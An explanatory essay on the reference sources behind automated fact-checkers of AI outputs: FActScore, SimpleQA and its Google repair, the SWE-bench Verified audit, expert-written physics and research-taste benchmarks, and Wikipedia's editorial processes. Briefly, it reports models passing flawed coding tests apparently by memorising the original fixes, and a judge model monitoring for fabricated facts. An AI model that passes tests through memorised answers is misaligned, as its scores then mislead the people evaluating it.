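# Who maintains the reference truth behind automated fact-checkers of AI outputs

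## What an automated fact-checker compares a claim with

An automated fact-checker of AI outputs is a program that reads text from an AI model, picks out the factual claims and returns a verdict on each one. Developers build such programs because language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts (usually called hallucination), and because the models write more than human readers could check. The program cannot observe the world directly, so it compares each claim with a body of statements that it treats as correct, which may be an encyclopedia, a page of search results, a medical guideline, a fact-checking organisation's archive or the answer key to a test. This body of statements is the reference, and its maintainer is whoever can add to it, correct it, delete from it or withhold it.

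Even a checker that compared claims with its reference perfectly would reproduce every mistake in the reference, and a person who sees only the verdict cannot detect them. It therefore matters in practice who writes the reference, pays for it and can change it.

### One sentence through the checker

In the best-known design, *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for short biographies and checked them against English Wikipedia. One sentence in their data lists television programmes for the performer Ylona Garcia: *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

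The checker first uses a language model to split the sentence into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. This sentence yields eight: that Garcia has appeared in TV shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, that the letters stand for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party, and, for each of the other two programmes, that she has appeared in it and that it is a TV show. Deciding where to split takes judgement. Human annotators who reviewed the model's work broke claims up further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

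Next, the program retrieves the five passages most relevant to each claim from the person's Wikipedia article. Each passage is at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Min and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. The program then puts the passages and the claim into a prompt that asks a second language model whether the claim is true or false.

Human annotators checked the Garcia sentence to provide a reference for the automated version's results. They found support in Wikipedia for the first four claims but none for her appearances in the other two programmes. They marked the last two claims, that those programmes are TV shows, as irrelevant because they don't matter if her appearances are unsupported. Irrelevant claims still count towards the total, so the sentence scores four out of eight.

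The automated checker, though, compares a claim with five passages, not the whole encyclopedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from the version that judged individual claims best, and in 21 of them the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim.

Newer checkers follow the same steps with different components. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a procedure in which the company's o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer. Further copies of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, browse the web and mark each one true, false or unsure. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) presents a checker that gets its evidence from Google's AI Mode, in which a Google model summarises the search results, so one company has already ranked and reworded the evidence. This checker also combines the verdicts on individual claims differently. One unverifiable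 claim makes an otherwise true statement unverifiable, and one false atomic claim makes the whole statement false, so the Garcia sentence would get no credit for its four good claims.

### The score and what it assumes

Write $y$ for a model's response, $A_y$ for the atomic claims in it and $C$ for the knowledge source. The score of one response is the share of its claims that $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

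The bracketed term is 1 when $C$ supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answered. Declining a hard question therefore doesn't lower the score, nor does leaving out most of what a reader would want to know. For this reason, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the number of claims per answer next to the score.

The formula makes sense only under three assumptions, which the paper spells out.

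Whether $C$ supports a claim must not be debatable. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of hard facts. Even so, pairs of annotators disagreed on between 4% and 12% of labels, depending on which model had written the text, and about 70% of the disagreements came from debatable claims. One example is whether Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. His Wikipedia article was titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but he commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it.

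Every claim must count equally. Whether *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as whether Garcia was ever on it. In an answer about a drug, the dose would count as much as the year the drug came to market.

$C$ must also not contradict itself, because otherwise the verdict depends on which passage the search happens to find. Wikipedia, for example, gave 2008 in one place and 2009 in another as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See. Researchers have since measured how common such contradictions are.

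The 2023 FActScore results, in which InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%, are now out of date. Two years later, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, with browsing, got 1.0% of claims wrong on FActScore's own prompts, and that model is also more than a year old. OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it used a different checker and the open web as its reference. Changing the checker alone can move a score considerably. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rescored stored biographies using a new pair of open models. GPT-4's biographies, which had scored 73.1 and 59.9 under the two original checkers, scored 50.1 under the new one, though the ranking of the ten models compared barely changed. FActScore is therefore decent for ranking models but unreliable as a measure of how often any one of them is right.

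### Supported and true

The formula deliberately has no term for truth. Min and colleagues hold that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider trustworthy, because sources conflict and a checker has to follow one. This is a reasonable engineering decision, but it leaves the hard part of deciding what is true to whoever picks $C$ and whoever maintains it.

A claim can be true even if the reference source does not support it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, searched the rest of the web, and found that three were true. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was in Google Books but missing from Wikipedia. The sample is tiny and they picked it from the part of Wikipedia where coverage is thinnest, so the 10% figure is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. FActScore makes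 the problem harder to see because its only label for failure, "not supported", covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it never mentions. *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 studies by Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), describes checkers that instead sort claims into supported, refuted and inconclusive.

A claim can have support and still be false, or at least contradict what experts think. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the long research reports that AI agents now write. Checking such a report against its own citations confirms that some text supports each sentence, but doesn't show whether that text is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

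For some claims, the choice of source determines the verdict. In 2025 Donald Trump said that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that CNN and other outlets called this false, while spending records on the White House website appeared to support it. Their checker prefers primary sources, on the grounds that news outlets add their own interpretation. But in this case the primary source was a website that Trump himself controlled.

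A fact-checker needs a reference time, the date as of which it should judge a claim, as well as fresh evidence. For example, AVeriTeC, a collection of test claims, includes the statement that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks do not protect the public from coronavirus. The stored evidence for this claim is from 2020, and its label is "true". Eldifrawi and colleagues' search found a 2021 article describing the early advice against masks and its later reversal, and three language models then all labelled the claim false. The researchers count this as new evidence correcting old, but it looks more like a new error, because the claim is about what an official once said, and a later change of advice does not alter that.

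### Kinds of reference, and where checkers work

FActScore's reference is a snapshot, a copy frozen at one date. Anyone can rerun the test with the same evidence, but that evidence becomes dated. OpenAI's grader and CAAFC use live search, which provides current evidence, but two runs a month apart may retrieve different pages. Some checkers rely on published verdicts, the articles in which professional fact-checkers rate a claim. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark for checkers, ties each of its claims to such an article. In medicine, the reference may be a guideline, a set of recommendations that an expert body issues and revises. The simplest reference is an answer key, the list of correct answers to a fixed set of questions.

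Laboratories use checkers mostly to grade models before release, as in the GPT-5 card. A checker can also sit between a model and its user to filter or repair answers. CAAFC, which returns corrections with links to sources, is built for this. Some developers feed the verdicts back into training as a reward for accuracy, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives this use as a reason for wanting small, cheap checkers. The most recent use is monitoring. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then used a judge model to look for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts.

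If an error in the reference leads a fact-checker to reject a true claim, the harm depends on how the checker is used. On a test, the model loses a point. In a filter, the true sentence is removed from somebody's answer. In training, the model learns to stop making the claim.

### Four faults

A reference can be wrong, or unfit to settle a claim, in four ways.

- It is stale if it was right when somebody wrote it and events or evidence have overtaken it. Example: the answer key of SelfAware, a 2023 test, still gives China as the most populous country, when the answer is now India.
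- A statement in it is contested if informed people or reliable sources disagree about it. Example: the mice.
- It is biased if its coverage, sources or wording lean systematically one way. Example: an encyclopedia with full biographies of European politicians and two-line entries on African ones, against which a checker will fail far more true claims about the Africans.
- It is captured if a party with an interest in the content controls it, against the reference's own rules. Example: a company's staff take over the encyclopedia article on their product and keep deleting the paragraph about its recall.

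Staleness is the easiest of these to measure. The China example comes from *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answer keys' entries for those questions no longer matched. Some of the mismatches are lookup errors, because the lookup was right only about 90% of the time in a manual check.

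An outdated answer key penalizes better-informed models more. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 9% to 11% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test, compared with 17% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also helped to extract the "current" answers, which may bias the result in its favor.

### False alarms

The same thing happens with any faulty reference, and we can calculate how fast. Suppose a model's claims are true with probability $p$, and the reference is wrong about a claim with probability $e$. Assume that every claim answers a yes-or-no question, that the model's errors and the reference's errors are independent, and that the checker follows its reference perfectly.

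The checker flags a claim whenever the claim and the reference disagree. That happens when the claim is true and the reference is wrong, with probability $pe$, and when the claim is false and the reference is right, with probability $(1-p)(1-e)$. If both are wrong they agree, and the falsehood passes. The share of flagged claims that are in fact true is then

$$\frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

Here is what that gives for 10,000 claims with $e$ at 3%, an assumed value:

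| Model is right | True claims flagged | False claims flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms | False claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 180 | 3,880 | 4% | 120 |
| 90% | 270 | 970 | 22% | 30 |
| 98% | 294 | 194 | 60% | 6 |
| 99% | 297 | 97 | 75% | 3 |

From the second row down, the number of false alarms hardly grows, while the number of real errors dwindles. When the model's error rate equals the reference's, half of all flags are false alarms. Once the model's error rate falls below the reference's, a flag is more likely to result from an error in the reference than from one in the model. This happens as models improve, even if the reference gets no worse.

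Faulty references also make progress look smaller than it is. On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's, a nearly threefold reduction. If the grader's reference had been wrong on a hypothetical 3% of those claims, solving the equation for $p$ gives real error rates of about 10.5% and 1.6%, a more than sixfold reduction. Any other $e$ above zero that fits the measured rates also gives a larger reduction than the measured one.

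Of the assumptions, the yes-or-no condition affects the result least. When a question has many possible wrong answers, a wrong answer from the model will usually differ from a wrong answer in the reference. The checker then catches a few more falsehoods, but the shares in the table barely change.

A checker catches fewer errors when its reference shares the model's sources. A model that learned from Wikipedia will tend to repeat Wikipedia's mistakes, and a Wikipedia-based checker will pass them. If the reference's errors were independent of the model's, a reference that is wrong 3% of the time would flag about 3% of a flawless model's claims. OpenAI's total on the FActScore prompts was only 1.0%, so either the web, as the grader read it, was wrong on less than about 1% of these claims, or the model had browsed the same web and copied its errors. Copying would cause fewer false alarms but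 let more falsehoods pass, and the score would be the same.

No real checker follows its reference perfectly either. OpenAI's production grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, the company concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did, though it gives no count. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers misjudge accuracy by different amounts for different systems, so comparing two models does not cancel out the errors.

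Tests of the checkers themselves provide evidence that faulty reference labels can make correct judgments count as errors. In these tests, the checker takes the model's place and human labels are the reference. Huang and colleagues' checker agreed with the labels of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 84.6% of the time. After they audited the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7%. On another set, Factcheck-Bench, the figure rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. In both cases, over 60% of the checker's apparent errors were due to wrong, ambiguous or badly scoped labels. These results should be discounted a little because the team audited its own program and looked only at disagreements, so it could not find cases where the checker agreed with a wrong label.

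Seo and colleagues got a similar result from 1,749 examples out of 14 test sets. They ran four language models as checkers, collected the cases where at least one contradicted the human label, and used other models to discard those where the checker's reasoning was visibly poor. People then inspected the remaining 344 cases. The label was wrong in 117, the case was ambiguous in 159, and the checker was clearly mistaken in only 68. The discarding step favours the checkers, so these proportions don't apply to all disagreements. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth.

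Hiring experts does not reduce $e$ to zero. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists sentences to check in their own fields, with claims whose answers were already known hidden among them. The specialists knew there would be hidden tests, and they got 60.8% of them right. Most of the hidden claims were authentic sentences with a planted error, so the 39.2% error rate overstates how often an expert would mislabel an ordinary sentence. When the same specialists reviewed the verdicts and evidence of successive AI checkers instead of starting from nothing, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds.

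OpenAI's recent documents suggest that it has run into the same problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that HealthBench, a test that grades health answers against written criteria, is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. The GPT-5.6 card says that fabricated facts are very rare and that the judge model looking for them has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms. That judge works from the model's written reasoning rather than an encyclopedia, but rare errors affect it the same way.

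For factuality, both cards now report results on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Models are known to make mistakes on these prompts, so using them deliberately lowers $p$ in the formula and makes a flag more likely to mark a real error. One of the two measures is whether the new model repeats the specific mistake the user reported, so the reference for that measure starts with the user's complaint.

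## The SimpleQA answer key, written by one laboratory and repaired by another

A grader with an answer key only has to decide whether a model's answer matches the key, but keys contain mistakes. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI published in 2024, is useful for studying these mistakes because two laboratories have worked on its key and reported what they found. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Models normally answer without searching the web, so the test measures what they remember.

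### How OpenAI wrote the key

OpenAI paid people it calls AI trainers to write the questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and that the trainer had to link to a page supporting it. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different website domains.

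The two-domain rule offers less protection than it seems to, because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions and other websites often copy from it.

To estimate how many errors were left, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had misjudged 15. In another 13, the third trainer had answered incompletely or contradicted the source they cited. The remaining 28 were due to real problems with the test, so OpenAI estimated an error rate of "around 3%". With a sample of this size, the plausible range is roughly 2% to 4%.

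Besides wrong answers, the 28 included ambiguous questions, such as those asking for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For other questions, reputable sources conflicted. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Some questions had two right answers, such as one asking in which year the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

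The method also has a blind spot. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken page, their answers matched and nobody looked further.

### What Google changed

In September 2025 researchers at Google published *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a smaller, corrected version of SimpleQA. They first cut the 4,326 questions to 1,218, mostly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Many questions were near-duplicates (119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), and more than half of the answers were dates or people's names. The researchers also dropped 809 questions whose source websites had opted out of certain uses by AI companies' crawlers.

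They then used several search-equipped models and OpenAI's original links to look for conflicting sources. They removed 101 questions with non-numeric answers that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, and corrected some other entries. They also removed 44 questions with numeric answers because the sources' figures were not all within 5% of the key. Together, these checks removed 145 of the 1,218 questions.

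Finally, they changed how the grader treats numbers. OpenAI's grader had required a match to the last significant figure. If a model answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, the grader marked it wrong because the key listed 8,282. The new key accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365.

Haas and colleagues reported the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, after every step. The score is an F1, which averages the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini almost always attempts an answer, so its F1 is close to its overall percentage correct.

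| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search for conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct non-numeric questions | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for some numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The same model scored 4.4 points higher with the repaired answer key. About 1.9 of those points came solely from accepting numbers within a range, which changed around 20 answers from wrong to right. Whether that counts as correcting errors is debatable. For example, one question asks for the "exact" number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new key accepts answers that are off by 100,000.

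The repair could also have missed small errors in the key. The grader still requires an exact match for counts of 50 or less, but the search for conflicts ignored differences within 5%. If the key gave 40 and every source gave 41, the question could stay in the test and the grader would mark 41 wrong, unless someone noticed during the manual review.

### Why 145 in 1,218 is not the 3%

The removals come to 11.9% of the questions, four times OpenAI's estimated error rate. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI understated its error rate by that much.

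OpenAI counted a fault only when a third person gave a different answer and the researchers then judged the test to be at fault. Google removed a question when its sources conflicted, even if the key's answer was better supported. A person who opens one page and finds the listed answer there won't learn that another page disagrees. The 145 questions Google removed therefore include some whose listed answers were probably right, and they leave out some real errors that Google corrected instead.

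Gemini's scores support this reading. They imply that the grader had accepted Gemini's answer on roughly 50 of the 145 removed questions, and perhaps more, since some of the later gain came from corrected entries. Some of those 50 answers may be mistakes that Gemini had learned from the same websites, but probably not all of them are.

OpenAI also drew its 1,000 questions at random from the whole test, while Google's 1,218 remained after several rounds of selection, some of which favoured hard questions. Selection can't explain the whole gap, though. If 3% of all 4,326 entries were faulty, there would be about 130 faulty entries, fewer than Google removed from a set less than a third of the size.

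A key can look much worse still when a fault is defined differently. In *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) audited InfoSeek, which asks questions about pictures and supplies Wikipedia articles as evidence. They found that the articles did not support about 22% of the answers, mainly because InfoSeek's creators had taken the answers from Wikidata, a separate database. Many of the unsupported answers may be true, but a model that follows the supplied evidence is still marked wrong. Ma and colleagues also found that repairing the answers and the ambiguous questions changed which methods ranked highest.

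### Hard questions attract wrong answers

A test stops being useful once every model passes it, so its designers prefer questions that models fail. But a model that answers correctly also fails if the key is wrong. Selecting questions that models fail therefore picks up errors in the key along with hard questions.

OpenAI's trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A trainer who had the facts wrong would mark correct answers as wrong, which helped the question qualify. When choosing between similar questions, Google's researchers preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

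Suppose a share $e$ of the entries is faulty, that every model fails those, and that all the models fail a soundly keyed question with probability $q$. If the designers keep only the questions that every model fails, the faulty share becomes

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,q}$$

With $e$ at 3%:

| Chance that all models fail a sound question | Faulty share of the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
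| 5% | 38% |
| 1% | 76% |

As models improve, $q$ falls, and a growing share of the questions that nobody can answer have bad keys. For the same reason, false alarms outnumber the real errors a checker catches when it grades a very accurate model.

The effect in SimpleQA Verified was weaker than the table implies, because models sometimes repeat the key's mistakes and Google applied its preference mostly within groups of similar questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original test and 54.0 on the 1,218 questions, so the selection can't have been very severe, at least for that model. Google also did most of the selecting before the repair, which gave it a chance to remove the errors it had collected. The last selection step came after the repair, but it dropped only the 73 questions that all the leading models had solved. Even if none of those were faulty, dropping them would raise the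 faulty share by only 7% in relative terms, for example from 3% to 3.2%.

Correcting the answer key made the test easier, but dropping the easy questions made it harder again. The average score across models ended up almost exactly where it had started, so someone comparing only the two averages would think the original key had been fine.

### A developer that leads on its own test

Google now maintains the official SimpleQA Verified leaderboard. When it published the test, its own Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with a score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3.

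There is a decent case for this arrangement. Checking thousands of obscure facts is tedious, and somebody has to pay for it. A company with a strong model is well placed to find errors, because the key is more often wrong when a strong model disagrees with it. Google had a commercial reason to look for entries that caused Gemini's correct answers to be marked wrong, and OpenAI apparently hadn't looked hard enough for errors. Google also published the questions, answers and grading code, so competitors can check its work.

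The published scores show little evidence that Google's changes favored its own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro already ranked first on the original SimpleQA, 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5, and its lead fell to 3.3 points after the changes.

The argument against having an AI laboratory repair the test is that its incentives affect which errors it finds. Google's researchers decided which conflicts mattered, how much error to allow in numerical answers and which models to use for selecting hard questions. The last choice probably affected the scores. GPT-4o, one of the three selecting models, scored 3.5 points lower than on the original test. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, probably because they tend to fail the same questions as their predecessor Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another of the selecting models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third, lost only 1.4, which is within the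 noise. This could have happened without anyone at Google intending it, but an outside maintainer would have had less reason to be comfortable with it.

The scoring rule matters even more for Claude. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and was right on 54.1% of those, close to Gemini's 55.9%, but its F1 was 28.3, about half of Gemini's. The accuracy comparison favors Claude a little, since a model that declines often tends to answer the questions it finds easier. Google took the scoring rule from OpenAI.

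Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs the test itself and reports the plain percentage correct, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 it added an instruction telling models to give their best guess, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been declining 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Across the models it retested, the share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The answer key is public, so anyone can correct it or train a model on it, and Epoch suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had the test in its training data.

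Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, the highest score Google has announced, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models answered from memory, and several generations of models have appeared since. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools scored nearly perfectly even in 2025, although a model that searches may find the page from which the key's author copied the answer.

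Google DeepMind chose a different arrangement for FACTS, a newer set of factuality tests. Kaggle, a data-science platform, holds the private half of the questions, runs the models and publishes the results. This makes it harder to train on the answers but does less to address the conflict of interest, because Google owns Kaggle, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on FACTS too.

### Tests that rejected working code

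In programming, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests that the model's code must pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real open-source projects. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older set. It then discarded the bad ones, so this key had already been repaired once.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses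 any other name fails. In another, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the tests cover.

The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, but a headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as a share of all the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had failed, which is an efficient way to find bad entries but a poor way to estimate how common they are. The 82 bad problems are 16.4% of the whole set. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests evidently accept at least some correct solutions.

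A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that cites two public leaderboards, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026, which would require passing at least 57 of the 82. Some of those problems may have been more solvable than the engineers thought, but memorisation is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes. A flawed key can reward a model for having seen the answers, because a model that has memorised the fix also knows the name of the function.

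The Decoder also pointed out that retiring a contaminated test could suit OpenAI, because contamination may make rivals' models look better. That's possible, but OpenAI reported contamination in its own model as well as everyone else's, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

### Experts corrected by a model

Specialists contributed the 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Each would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so grading requires little judgement.

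OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run code. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. On a test this small, each such error lowers a correct model's score by two percentage points.

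They found the errors by looking where Astra, the best model, disagreed with the key. They would have missed any error that Astra shared, and shared errors were possible because some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also discovered that two questions didn't specify a convention, and they widened the key to accept the conventions the models had used. Both changes look justified, but they made both after seeing the models' answers.

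The only problem Astra failed, which every other model also failed, is to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". The last unsolved problem on the test is therefore also one of its most questionable, as one would expect from the selection effect.

### When the key is an opinion

The physicists could find their mistakes by redoing a calculation, but for some tasks nobody can do that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The key records which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models they tested, at 60%. Here too, the company behind the test made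 the top model, and an older Claude model had written the proposals.

Each entry in the key is one person's judgement. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

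The 77% agreement rate isn't a ceiling for models either. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal and each researcher independently identifies it with the same probability $a$. Two researchers then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, and setting this to 0.77 gives an $a$ of about 0.87. A model that always chose the better proposal would score about 87%, because the key would be wrong in the other 13% of pairs. If some pairs have no truly better proposal, the calculation doesn't apply to them, and it is unclear what a high score would mean.

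A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too few resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. I expect more time would help with some disagreements but not most.

Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that about a third of the disagreements came from a misreading, a confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, all of which more time could fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, or from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

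Only Claude Fable 5 did detectably better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. A low score could reflect poor judgement. Baig and colleagues found that the models they tested gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and this bias explains part of the shortfall. When they hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A model could also be right about some of the pairs where it disagrees with the key, as Astra was about the physics, but the only way to find out would be to carry out both proposals and compare the results.

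## English Wikipedia and its volunteer editors

When editors of English Wikipedia disagree about a fact, they mostly check what reliable publications have printed instead of trying to work out who is right. That rule lets strangers with opposite views write one encyclopedia of about 7 million articles. It also shapes FActScore's verdicts and most of SimpleQA's answer key. Ryan McGrady explains on Techdirt, a technology blog, that AI developers give Wikipedia more weight in training than most of the web.

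Volunteers write and control the text of English Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation is the charity that runs the servers and raises the money. It seldom intervenes in articles, and when it does, the reason is often legal, according to a draft article in The Signpost, the volunteers' newspaper.

### How editors settle a disputed sentence

Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores a disputed sentence. That editor must cite a reliable published source that directly supports the wording, or anyone may delete it. The policy excludes even true statements if no reliable source has published them, a rule it summarized for years as "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiable but not false*, an advisory essay on Wikipedia, says this doesn't mean editors are indifferent to truth, and warns them against repeating everything that reliable sources claim.

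When reliable sources conflict, the neutrality policy requires editors to describe each view in proportion to its weight in those sources. They may not present a seriously contested opinion as fact. Rhododendrites (2025), a long-standing editor, explains in the essay *With Grokipedia, top-down control of knowledge is new again* that this shifts the argument from truth itself to which sources to use and how.

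Editors argue on the article's public talk page. If the discussion stalls, any participant can open a request for comment, which invites editors from elsewhere on the site and usually runs for about a month. An experienced editor who took no part then writes a decision, and should weigh the arguments against policy instead of counting votes. This gives that editor a lot of discretion in a close case. Anyone unhappy with the result can start a new discussion later.

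Administrators, who are volunteers elected by other editors, can temporarily lock a page during a dispute. Articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict have a milder but permanent lock, which allows edits only from accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel above the administrators, punishes misconduct but does not rule on what an article should contain. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the topic, six of them pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israeli, according to press accounts. It also created a penalty that limits an editor to making a third of their edits on the topic.

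Anyone who audits a checker can also use Wikipedia's public history of every article, which shows what the page contained on a given day, who changed it and what reason they gave. A laboratory's answer key normally has no such record. Another useful tool is the list of "perennial sources", where editors record how past discussions rated frequently discussed publications. The list saves them from explaining again why they don't accept InfoWars, an American conspiracy site. Rhododendrites defends the list but concedes that editors now use it to cut short debates they should have case by case.

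One rating can affect many articles. In June 2024 editors declared the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They still accept it as a source on antisemitism when Israel and Zionism are not involved. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it.

All of this depends on someone checking the articles. Italian Wikipedia, which works similarly, had an article for eighteen years about a "train of shame", on which communist militants supposedly attacked Italian refugees at Bologna station in 1947. *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025) reports that the article included three unrelated photographs, one of which showed a Holocaust train. Editors removed them only after an outside group published an investigation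 in October 2025. A fact-checker that used the article before then would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

### The "Gaza genocide" article

An editor created this article on 29 December 2023 under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Within a week an administrator had restricted editing to experienced accounts. In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". By autumn 2025 its opening sentence defined the subject, without attribution, as Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza. Editors call this style writing "in Wikipedia's voice".

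Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger in 2001, objected on the talk page on 2 November 2025. He argued that the claim of genocide is highly contested, so the neutrality policy requires editors to attribute it, and that under the policy's own terms editors cannot override this requirement by consensus. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that Wales preferred an opening saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies have either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. On CNN on 3 November, he called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time.

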